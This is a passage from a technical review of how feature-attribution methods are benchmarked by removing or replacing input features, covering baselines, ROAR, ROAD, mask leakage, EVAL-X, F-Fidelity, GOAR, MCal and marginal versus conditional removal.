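*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) changes the score instead of looking for a better baseline. It compares attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images in 40 versions of the removal test, which combine five fills, four patch sizes and two differently trained ResNet-50 networks. The fills are the dataset's average colour, content from a random training image, a colour sampled from the image itself, a simple extension of the surrounding pixels, and realistic content generated by a diffusion model.

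Most-relevant-first removal produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and least-relevant-first removal produced 23. The disagreement reached the top places, as these results for three methods show (LRP is layer-wise relevance propagation):

| Fill | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradients | LRP, gradients, Integrated Gradients |
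| Diffusion model | LRP, gradients, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, gradients |

As they point out, someone who wanted to promote a particular method could choose the version of the test that suits it.

Part of the problem is that the fill limits how far a good method can beat random removal. Suppose a harsh fill destroys predictions so quickly that removing patches in random order gives an area of 0.2. Because the area must lie between 0 and 1, most-relevant-first removal can beat random by at most 0.2, and least-relevant-first removal by at most 0.8. If a gentler fill gives a random area of 0.7, these limits become 0.7 and 0.3. The experiments fit this account. With gentler fills, the methods tended to be further apart under most-relevant-first removal (a correlation of 0.88) and closer together under least-relevant-first removal (−0.92).

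Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract one area from the other and call the result the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = area (least relevant first) − area (most relevant first).

A random ranking scores 0 on average, and the maximum is 1 whatever the fill. The combined score reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 in the separate tests to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The scores also varied less. For LRP, the standard deviation across the 40 versions was about 0.02 with the combined score, compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for its improvement over random in the separate tests. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) applies the score to language models by blocking attention to the removed tokens.

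Picard and colleagues tried the combined score on their own ResNet with 10 baselines and 12 attribution methods, and found the rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They think Blücher and colleagues got a more favourable result because the fills used there removed too little information. That explanation is open to question, because how much a fill removes depends on the measure. Filling with content from a random training image quickly lowered the network's confidence in the original class, so by that measure it removed a lot. But it also gives the network something else to recognise, so it may remove little by Picard and colleagues' measure, which considers the scores of all classes together.

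The two-feature model supports their doubts about the combined score. Gradient × input scores 2.50 − 1.50 = 1.00 with zeros and 2.48 − 3.43 = −0.95 with means. Plain gradients score −1.00 and 0.95, so the winner still changes with the baseline. Subtracting the areas corrects for how quickly a fill destroys predictions in general, but not for which features are close to their baseline values, because that affects both removal orders.

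Baer and colleagues found a similar dependence on the baseline in their time-series experiments. Their degradation score also compares the two removal orders, yet changing only the fill turned a good result into one worse than random. The symmetric score clearly improves on a single removal order, but a ranking based on one baseline still needs checking with others.

### The advantage of sharing a baseline with the test

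Attribution methods that remove features also use a baseline, and they tend to do best when the test uses the same one. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with four of their fills (all except the diffusion model, which was too slow) and tested each set with all four. On the combined score, the Shapley values whose fill matched the test's came first in three of the four tests and trailed by 0.0015 in the other. Shapley values with the least suitable fill scored between 0.036 and 0.072 lower than the matching ones.

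A gap of that size can change which method wins only when the scores are close. In the test that replaced removed pixels by extending the surrounding ones, Shapley values computed the same way scored 0.47, and those computed with the average colour, the worst of the four baselines, scored 0.40. LRP, the best of the methods that need no removal, scored 0.35, and gradient × input scored 0.05. Shapley values still ranked first with the average colour, but their lead over LRP fell by more than half.

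In the RISE paper, a well-known example, the method and the deletion test both use zero as the baseline. RISE beat LIME in that test by only 0.014. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments with Shapley values, the least suitable fill worsened the score by 0.011 to 0.015 in the comparable most-relevant-first test. The shared baseline could have given RISE an advantage of about that size, although the methods and test settings differ, so this doesn't show that RISE won because of it. A second deletion test with another fill would have made the result more convincing.

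### What would a good baseline have to do?

Picard and colleagues say a baseline should remove information and keep the image close to the training data. They measure information removal by how far the network's logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) shrink as the fill covers more of the image, and closeness by the same nearest-image distance as before.

None of the 11 baselines both removed the information and kept images close to the training data. Those that removed the most information also pushed images furthest from the training data, while those that kept images closer to it left more information in place. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which zero masking may create artefacts but interpolation may leave some of the original information behind.

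A picture made entirely of baseline should also not lead the network to favor any class. Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50V2 such pictures for eight baselines, and it predicted a class with high confidence for most of them. This weakens Ancona and colleagues' argument for zero, which relied on an all-zero input producing an output close to zero. That may be true of some networks, but a tester has to check the one being tested.

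For this reason, Picard and colleagues build a separate baseline for each network. They search for an image that makes all the activations entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible:

minimise ‖h(image)‖²,

where h(image) is the list of those activations. If they all reached zero, the last layer would have nothing to work with and would output only its biases. To keep the image from turning into meaningless noise, they describe it as a sum of wave patterns, fix the strength of each pattern at its average over the dataset, and adjust only the positions of the waves.

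The resulting images differ greatly among the nine networks tested, which supports the idea that "empty" means something different for each network. On the two measures used, the new baseline struck a better balance than the others between removing information and keeping images close to the training data.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this result:

- The search may stop at an image that isn't the best one, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge.
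- The logits depend directly on the activations that the search pushes towards zero, so it is no surprise that they shrink.
- Zero activations guarantee only that the network's internal description is no further from the training data than the training image with the smallest activations. That distance could still be large.
- The search looks only at a picture made entirely of baseline, while a deletion test mostly uses mixtures of baseline and original pixels.

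Nobody knows the true ranking of these attribution methods on a ResNet, so the new baseline's better balance between the two measures isn't direct evidence that its ranking is more accurate.

### The husky in the snow

Picard and colleagues argue against using an image generator to replace the removed region with something realistic. They use the well-known example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background.

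A faithful heatmap for this classifier marks the snow, so the tester removes the snow first in a deletion test. The generator then fills the gap with new snow, based on the rest of the picture. The prediction doesn't change, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor score. A heatmap that wrongly marks the dog does no worse, because the generator replaces the dog with more snow, which may even strengthen the prediction.

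They also show two very different heatmaps, one of them random. Both would get similar deletion scores because the generator reconstructs nearly the same scene from the two masked pictures. They conclude that a baseline shouldn't depend on the image it fills, but leave open whether better generators could solve the problem.

Blücher and colleagues are more favourable to generated fills. In their tests, diffusion preserved the network's confidence in the original class better than any other fill. A vision transformer's predictions and internal activations were also much the same for these pictures as when they dropped the tokens. This is good evidence that generated fills cause little disruption of their own. But preserving that confidence is an advantage only if the generator hasn't put back the evidence for the original class, and in the husky example it has.

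*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu et al., 2026) uses diffusion models to reconstruct masked regions and reports that its judgements differ significantly from those of earlier tests and are more reliable. In the husky example, if a generator can guess the snow from the rest of the picture, an unchanged prediction correctly shows that hiding the snow removed little information, but it doesn't show that the classifier ignored the snow.

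## Can a model be trained to treat zero as missing?

A tester can keep a simple fill and train a model to expect it, instead of searching for a better one. A classifier trained on thousands of pictures with holes in them should stop classifying them as crosswords. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Jain and colleagues also applied their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), to their own ResNet. Retraining greatly reduces the damage from the mask, but the test then evaluates a different model from the one the attributions describe, and the new model can learn to predict the class from the mask.

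### How ROAR works

ROAR has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original images, and use an attribution method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored fraction of pixels with the dataset's average value for each colour channel.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
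5. Repeat the training until there are five classifiers, and average their accuracy.

The channel averages become exactly zero after normalisation, so this is zero masking on the normalised scale. Lower accuracy counts as better, because it suggests that the attribution method found pixels a new model needs.

Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50 on three collections of photographs: ImageNet, Birdsnap (species of birds) and Food-101 (dishes). They removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They tested 18 attribution methods, and also ran a version of the test that keeps the top-scored pixels and removes the rest. In total, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

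The original network classified 76.68% of complete ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so retraining cut the drop from 76 points to 13. The accuracy gap between the original and retrained networks doesn't exactly measure the mask's effect, because a retrained network may use cues that the original ignored.

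### A new model may use other features

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are both +1 for one class and both −1 for the other. The original model uses only x₁. Zero is the average of each feature, so a zero favours neither class.

| Feature set to zero | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50% | 100% |
| x₂ | 100% | 100% |
| both | 50% | 50% |

A faithful attribution method ranks x₁ first, and an unfaithful one ranks x₂ first. Testing the original model distinguishes the two methods. ROAR gives them the same score because the retrained model learns to predict the class from whichever feature is left.

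Hooker and colleagues recognise that redundancy can delay the drop in accuracy until the last copy is removed. They test several removal fractions partly so that a sudden drop will reveal redundancy. But a sudden drop shows only that copies exist, not which one the original model used. They also warn that ROAR doesn't suit models that ignore some features, unless the tester masks those features before retraining. To do that, the tester must already know part of what the attribution method is supposed to find.

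The same problem affects an artificial dataset that they use to support retraining. Each example has 16 features,

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + εᵢ/10,

and the class depends on whether z is positive. The numbers aᵢ and dᵢ are fixed, and aᵢ is zero for all but four features, so only those four carry information about z. η is noise that all the features share, and εᵢ is separate noise in each one. The worst possible ranking puts the other 12 features first. When the researchers removed features in this order, the accuracy of the original linear model soon fell, but retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 had gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a terrible ranking.

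However, the original model does use those 12 features. The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, and the model can estimate it from the 12 features and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing the 12 breaks this subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. The early drop is therefore at least partly correct about the original model. ROAR's flat curve is also correct, but it describes what a retrained model needs.

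### Most methods lost to a random ranking

ROAR became well known for an unflattering result. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks on ImageNet, where lower is better:

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7% | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge filter | 72.9% | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Plain gradients | 72.9% | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
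| Guided Backprop | 72.3% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 69.4% | 41.6% | 11.1% |
| VarGrad | 69.2% | 39.2% | 10.4% |

The edge filter marks outlines without using the model. Guided Backprop computes gradients but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over such copies.

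Hooker and colleagues write that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random at every removal fraction on every dataset. In their figures, however, Guided Backprop was slightly ahead of random on all three datasets at 10% removal. Only Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad beat random by a wide margin.

Part of the poor result comes from the sign of the scores. The basic methods give negative scores to pixels that count against the class, so those pixels rank last. After 90% removal, the pixels with the most negative scores remain, and a new model can learn from them. When the researchers squared the scores, which moved strongly negative pixels to the top, the basic methods did slightly better than random. The original result therefore doesn't show that gradients contain no useful information.

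### When the mask gives away the class

A retrained model can also learn from the mask. Suppose a dataset contains pictures of an object on a plain background, labeled "left" or "right" by the object's position. An accurate attribution method marks the object, so the tester sets that half of the picture to zero. The zeros are now always on the side the label names. The retrained model learns this pattern and reaches 100% accuracy, although no pixel of any object remains. ROAR therefore gives the accurate method the worst possible score.

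Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example to introduce mask leakage, which they call class information leakage. They measure it with mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Two equally likely classes carry one bit of uncertainty. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling, then

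I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side is what a retrained model can learn about the class from the filled image. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the information about the class in the pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the tester wants to measure. I(C; M) is the information about the class in the mask. I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would add once the filled image is known. This last term is large when the fill hides the mask well, and it then cancels the mask's contribution.

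In the left/right example, the fill decides the whole result:

| Fill | I(C; x′ given M) | I(C; M) | I(C; M given x′) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Background that hides the mask perfectly | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on real images by training a ResNet-18 only on masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The masks showed which pixels the tester would remove, but contained no pixel values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. A second, much smaller network learned to tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error when the fill was a constant. A retrained model could therefore find the mask in the filled image and use it.

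This doesn't show how much the models in ROAR rely on the mask, since the remaining pixels may contain the same information. But it offers another possible explanation for the success of the random ranking. The retrained network may have done better with the Integrated Gradients masks because they revealed the class, whereas random masks are unrelated to it.

### Hiding the mask instead of retraining

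The remedy that Rong and colleagues propose is to make the filled pixels hard to spot. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

If the direct neighbours are 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.6, the pixel becomes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. When some neighbours are also missing, the program solves the equations for the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a model can't recognise filled pixels by their smoothness.

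The fill made the results of eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 much more consistent. Rong and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
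| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Mask leakage helps explain why the two removal orders rank methods differently under a constant fill. A leaking mask keeps accuracy high in both orders, which counts against a method when the most relevant inputs are removed first and in its favor when the least relevant are removed first. The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of four related methods in most-relevant-first removal and best in least-relevant-first removal. With the new fill, it ranked best in both.

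Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now changed the rankings so little. Their test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), evaluates the original model on filled images. For one attribution method, ROAR took 3,903 seconds and ROAD took 33 on the same hardware.

Dropping the retraining also means that the result is about the original model again, but the removal is weaker. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so filling in a single missing pixel from its neighbours restores much of its content. Rankings can also be consistent and still be wrong. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement between the removal orders may not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

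### Training on random masks

Another way to prevent leakage is to train on masks that are independent of the explanations. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Have We Learned to Explain?* for explanation methods that learn to select features. One such method, L2X, jointly trains a selector network that picks a few pixels and a second network that predicts the class from them.

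On MNIST, the predictor reached 96.0% accuracy when the selector could pick only one pixel. One pixel isn't enough to identify a handwritten digit, so the selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. ROAR wouldn't expose this, because a model trained on the selections can learn the same code.

EVAL-X, the test that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of disappearing. The positions of the missing pixels are random, so the evaluator has no code to learn. These are the results on MNIST, where a network that sees the full image reaches 97.8%:

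| Explanation method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X, their own method | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. On chest X-rays, where about half the patients had an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%.

Keeping each pixel with a 50% chance, however, prepares the evaluator better for some masks than for others. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so about 392 remain on average, and nearly all training images keep between 350 and 434. An image with one visible pixel is as unfamiliar to the evaluator as a half-blackened photograph is to an ordinary classifier. This hardly matters for L2X, since one pixel gives little information about the digit, but it could make other small selections look worse than they are. In an appendix, Jethani and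 colleagues compare the evaluator with models trained separately on each subset of features, and report similar results.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, deal with this by limiting how much the test can remove. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on inputs with up to a fraction β of their features missing at random. In the test, they remove a random sample of the top-ranked features, and never more than the same limit:

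number removed = min(α × s, β × N),

where s is the number of top-ranked features, α is the share of them to remove, and N is the total number of features. With N = 1,000, s = 300, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the tester would want to remove 150 features but stops at 100. One fine-tuned model serves for every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether the test ranks methods correctly by adding increasing amounts of random error to one attribution method. Versions with less error should rank higher, so they knew the right order in advance. On images, time series and text, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than the earlier tests did. This is better evidence than consistency alone, although sorting damaged copies of one method is probably easier than comparing different methods. Limiting the number of missing features doesn't make the test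 masks fully match those used in training, because a sample from the top-ranked pixels will cluster on the object, while the random training masks cover the whole picture.

EVAL-X and F-Fidelity both test a model other than the original. A fine-tuned copy is likely to stay closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but it can still learn to use features that the original did not. In the two-feature example, training the original model further with x₁ missing half the time would push it toward using x₂.

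### Blurred heatmaps score better

Stopping the leak doesn't remove every effect of the mask's shape. Song, Cha and Seo tested this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2026) by blurring heatmaps before using them. They rely on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. A blurred heatmap therefore can't contain more information about the model than the original.

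They used two filters. One was an ordinary blur, and the other replaced each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels. Across three image datasets, nine kinds of heatmap and three removal fractions, they made 81 comparisons for each filter:

| Test | Blur gave a better score | Maximum filter gave a better score |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

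This alone doesn't prove that the tests are wrong. Although blurring can't add information, it can average out random errors in neighbouring scores, which may make the ranking more accurate.

A comparison between two random masks is more convincing, because neither contains any information about the model. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed in scattered positions, but only 28% when the removed half formed a rectangle. Because accuracy fell further with the rectangle, ROAR would rate it as a far better explanation.

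Without retraining, the effect of shape can reverse. Scattered black patches hurt Balasubramanian and Feizi's ResNet-50 more than compact ones did. A network retrained on images with scattered holes can infer much of the picture from the pixels between them, but a large rectangle may cover the whole bird.

Among the unblurred heatmaps, smoothness accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed. This is only a correlation, and faithful heatmaps may also happen to be smooth. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the heatmaps next to the scores, but don't ask researchers to abandon ROAR or ROAD.

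They also give a two-feature example in which ROAR scores an unfaithful attribution method above a faithful one. X₁ always equals the class, and X₂ is a coin flip. If the model under study relies on X₂, a faithful method ranks X₂ first, but removing X₂ leaves X₁, and a retrained model still reaches 100% accuracy. A method that always ranks X₁ first, regardless of the model, scores better because removing X₁ lowers the retrained model's accuracy to 50%.

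### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to removing whole pixels. A pixel keeps all its information until it is removed, so a few untouched pixels can be enough to identify the class. They demonstrate this with 64 features that average +1 in one class and −1 in the other. When they added increasing amounts of noise to the correct attributions, ROAR and ROAD gave the same results at every noise level, because the new model could always use the remaining features.

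GOAR changes all the features a little instead. It subtracts v, the attributions scaled to a chosen size, from the image x. This can leave a visible trace of v, which would leak the class in the same way as a mask. GOAR therefore adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model to make the image realistic again. It then trains a new classifier on the altered images. Without the diffusion step, every attribution method did worse than random.

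Park and colleagues compared the tests on tabular data for which they knew the true features of a simple, interpretable model. On census income data, GOAR's scores correlated at 0.97 with the overlap between each method's top features and the true ones. The correlation was −0.75 for ROAR and −0.48 for EVAL-X, so more accurate methods tended to get worse scores from those two tests. Results were similar on home loan data.

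GOAR's good result may partly follow from its design. Park and colleagues use logistic regression as their example of an interpretable model, and its gradient points along the model's weights. Moving an input against the gradient also lowers the output faster than any other move of the same length. GOAR could therefore agree with the truth because both favour gradients, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad did score best in their experiments on real data. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels. They also list the computation required by the diffusion model as a major limitation.

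### Correcting the output of a frozen model

Retraining is impossible when the tester can't change the model, and expensive when the model is large. Sridhar and colleagues published a much cheaper correction, MCal, in March 2026. It leaves the model as it is and adjusts the class scores that come out:

R(z) = Wz + b,

where z is the list of scores before conversion to probabilities, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. With m classes, there are m² + m numbers to fit. That makes 20 for brain scans with three types of tumour and a "no tumour" class.

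To fit them, MCal uses pairs of complete and masked inputs. The objective rewards the corrected output for the masked input when it matches the class that the model predicted for the complete input. In symbols, MCal minimises the average of

CrossEntropy(R(f(x′)), predicted class of x),

where x is the complete input and x′ the masked one. This problem has no local minima in which the fitting could get stuck. Because the effect of the mask grows with its size, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of missing features.

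They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue samples), two of exam questions and three of tables. The models were a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost. They used zeros only for the images. They replaced removed words with a placeholder and filled removed table columns with averages.

By the paper's measure of missingness bias, MCal often did better than fine-tuning the whole model on masked inputs, though fine-tuning did better on the brain scans. MCal's advantage is surprising because a full model can learn any correction that MCal can apply to its output, and much more. However, the comparison favours MCal, which had a separate correction for each masking fraction, while a single fine-tuned model had to handle them all. With only one correction for all fractions, MCal typically did worse than fine-tuning.

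In the same experiments, XGBoost's built-in support for missing values increased the bias on two of the three tables. XGBoost uses the missing values in its training data to learn which way to send them at each split. If the training data has few missing values, XGBoost may have learned little about how to handle them.

### Can the correction hide lost evidence?

MCal's objective always rewards keeping the original class, even when the mask has removed the evidence for it. The table shows the effect this can have, using a made-up model with two classes. It gives the log-odds of a tumour, ln(p/(1 − p)), with the probability p in brackets. The mask removes a third of the evidence, and the black patches also lower every scan's log-odds by 3, towards "healthy".

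| Stage | Scan with a tumour | Healthy scan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scan | 3 (0.95) | −3 (0.05) |
| Effect of the lost evidence alone | 2 (0.88) | −2 (0.12) |
| Actual output for the masked scan | −1 (0.27) | −5 (0.01) |
| Correction that adds 3 | 2 (0.88) | −2 (0.12) |
| Correction that adds 3 and multiplies by 1.5 | 3 (0.95) | −3 (0.05) |

Adding 3 removes the effect of the black patches and leaves the effect of the lost evidence. Multiplying by 1.5 then masks the effect of the lost evidence too, so the measured drop for the tumour scan is zero instead of 0.07. The second correction scores better on MCal's objective, and an even larger multiplier would score better still, because the target is the class itself and not the original probability of 0.95.

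MCal can strengthen weak evidence in the model's output, but it can't recover evidence that masking has removed from that output. In real data, some scans of both kinds will give the same output after masking, and the correction can't tell them apart. At best, it can report how often scans with that output originally had each class. If the mask covers everything, all scans look alike, and the correction can only return the overall class frequencies.

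Accuracy against the true diagnosis is a fair test of this, because restoring confidence alone doesn't correct a wrong answer. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved accuracy at every masking fraction on the datasets they plotted. The masked outputs therefore contained usable information that the uncorrected predictions had lost.

Their evidence that MCal improves explanations is weaker. On the brain scans, the corrected model lost less confidence than the original both when they kept only the patches that LIME or SHAP ranked highest and when they removed the top-ranked patches. They count the first result as a better explanation and the second as greater robustness. But a correction that kept confidence high whatever the tester removed would improve both figures without making any explanation more faithful. Testing the corrected model with random rankings as well would show whether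 it still distinguishes important patches from unimportant ones.

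## What can be used in place of zero?

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 14 ways of removing a feature, and setting it to zero is only the simplest. Most of the others cost more, but a drop in the output also means something different under each one. The choice should therefore depend on what the tester wants to find out:

| What the tester wants to know | Replacement | What it requires |
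|---|---|---|
| How does this input differ from one chosen reference? | a fixed value | one run of the model |
| Which inputs does the model's formula use? | values from other rows of the data, whatever the remaining features are | one run for each row |
| What does this feature reveal that the others don't? | values that fit the remaining features | an estimate of how the features depend on each other |
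| Why this class and not that one? | the nearest realistic example of the other class | a trained image generator |
| What would the network do with only the visible part? | none, because the network skips the gap | access to the network's layers |

Whatever the replacement, the output should depend only on the features that remain. Covert and colleagues call the set of these features S and write the condition as

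F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x and x′ agree on S.

Zero meets this condition because it overwrites whatever was there. Several common alternatives don't.

### Fixed values

The mean is the usual substitute for zero. It takes one pass through the data to compute, and after that each masked input needs only one run of the model. It can fail when the model isn't linear. Suppose a model predicts complaints about an office from its temperature, f = (t − 21)², and half the offices in the data are at 16 °C and half at 26 °C. The model predicts 25 complaints for every office. The mean temperature is 21 °C, so replacing the temperature of a 26 °C office with the mean lowers the prediction from 25 to 0. The test shows a large effect, even though the two temperatures in the data give the same prediction.

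The median is less sensitive to extreme values, but it is zero in any column where more than half the entries are zero. In the earlier blood-group example, all four medians are zero if no group covers more than half the patients, so using the median is the same as zero masking.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It takes little compute, but it fails the condition above because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. Covert and colleagues point out that blurring doesn't remove large objects with little fine detail, such as mountains. Balasubramanian and Feizi add that a model may rely heavily on a region even when blurring that region has little effect, so a small drop is weak evidence that the region doesn't matter.

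Blur can also distort attributions. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) compared baselines for a network that distinguishes apples from oranges, which have the same shape but different colours. With a blurred baseline, the heatmaps tended to highlight the edges of the fruit, as if the network relied on shape. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, and blurring an evenly coloured apple changes its edges much more than its middle.

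Replacing each pixel with the valid value farthest from its own keeps a lot of information about the image. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a grey of 0.49 becomes white and a grey of 0.51 becomes black, so a faint shadow can become a sharp outline.

LIME does something similar with tables. It replaces a category with a random draw from the other categories, so a yes/no feature always flips. In the earlier sore-throat example, LIME would give the patient a cough and detect that its absence mattered. However, the drop then measures the effect of having a cough, not of leaving it unknown whether the patient has one.

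### The input that leaves the model most uncertain

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines an uninformative input as one that leaves the model as uncertain as possible about the class:

baseline = the x that maximises H(p(x)), where H(p) = −Σ p_c · ln p_c

and p_c is the probability that the model gives class c. With ten classes, the entropy H is highest when each has a probability of 0.1, which gives ln 10 ≈ 2.30. To find such an input, the tester starts from any input and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the entropy. This has to be done only once for each model.

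Tan tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only certain features determined the label. For each table, he trained a small network and tried every constant baseline in the range of the data. The constant that gave the most accurate attributions was close to the one that gave the highest entropy.

The handwritten digits had no known correct attributions, so he compared the attributions with a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods. For two networks the entropy peaked near zero, which may explain why zero often works. For two others it peaked well away from zero, and the constants that agreed best with the vote were shifted in the same direction. This evidence is weaker because the methods in the vote could share errors.

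Tan then scored attributions from several baselines by replacing the pixels with positive attributions and measuring how much less certain the network became. These are the average scores on the digits, where higher is better:

| Baseline for Integrated Gradients | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| None (random heatmap) | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Most distant value | 0.131 | 0.382 |
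| Blur | 0.274 | 0.517 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 |
| Maximum entropy, same value for every pixel | 0.277 | 0.542 |
| Maximum entropy, any value for each pixel | 0.321 | 0.511 |

The most distant value did worst, as the leaked outlines would suggest. Maximum entropy gave little or no gain, except on the fully connected network when each pixel had its own value. The test also favoured the new baseline, because it replaced pixels with the same maximum-entropy values. Even so, zero beat the version with a separate value for each pixel on the convolutional network.

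Maximum entropy can also fail because strong evidence on both sides leaves a model as uncertain as no evidence at all. Take a two-class model with z = 4x₁ − 4x₂ and p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both maximise the entropy, with p = 0.5, while (1, 0) gives p = 0.98. If we explain the prediction for (1, 0) using (0, 0) as the baseline, removing x₁ lowers p to 0.5 and removing x₂ changes nothing. Using (1, 1) instead swaps these effects, so which feature gets the credit depends on which maximum the search finds.

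Two baselines from earlier sections use related ideas. Izzo and colleagues choose a neutral value that puts the model's output at the user's decision threshold, and Picard and colleagues optimise an image to push the network's last activations towards zero.

### Averaging over other rows

Instead of looking for one neutral value, a tester can try many ordinary values and average the outputs:

F(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_removed)],

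where the removed features take their values from randomly chosen rows of the data. This is removal with the marginal distribution, meaning the distribution of the removed features on their own. In the office example it gives the right answer. The average prediction over other offices is 25, so the drop is 0.

Each row requires one run of the model, so explaining one prediction with 100 rows and a deletion curve of 20 steps takes 2,000 runs. Chen and colleagues suggest choosing rows at random if there are many, or using clustering to pick a small but varied set. The choice of rows also changes what the result means. To explain why an older man has a high predicted risk of death compared with other older men, the tester should draw the rows only from older men.

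Marginal removal fails when the features depend on each other. Suppose a health model uses weight and body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A patient weighs 50 kg, and the tester replaces her BMI with another patient's value of 35. This combination implies a height of 1.20 m, so no adult patient in the data is likely to match it. The model still returns a prediction, but training may never have constrained its output for inputs like this.

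Two variants produce even more combinations of this kind. One draws a value for each removed feature separately from that feature's own column, so a patient can end up with two blood groups. The other draws each value uniformly from the feature's whole range, so rare extreme values appear as often as typical ones.

### Averaging over values that fit

Conditional removal avoids impossible combinations by using only values that fit the remaining features:

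F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If the patient weighs 50 kg, the average covers only BMIs that occur at about that weight. Covert and colleagues argue that this conditional averaging is the only form of removal consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If f gives the correct probability of a disease given all the features, averaging it in this way gives the correct probability given the remaining ones. Marginal averages generally don't when the features are related.

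The difficulty is estimating the average. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose height is 5.879 feet. Few other people in a dataset, if any, have exactly that height, and a second condition such as exact weight leaves fewer still. Testers use several approximations:

- Accept near matches, such as heights within 0.025 feet. The tester has to decide what counts as near, and with many features there may still be too few matches.
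- Assume that the features follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. This is fast but can be badly wrong if the assumption is false.
- Train a generative model to produce the missing values, then average the predictor's output over many samples.
- Train a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the original model's output from whatever features remain. Each estimate then takes only one run.

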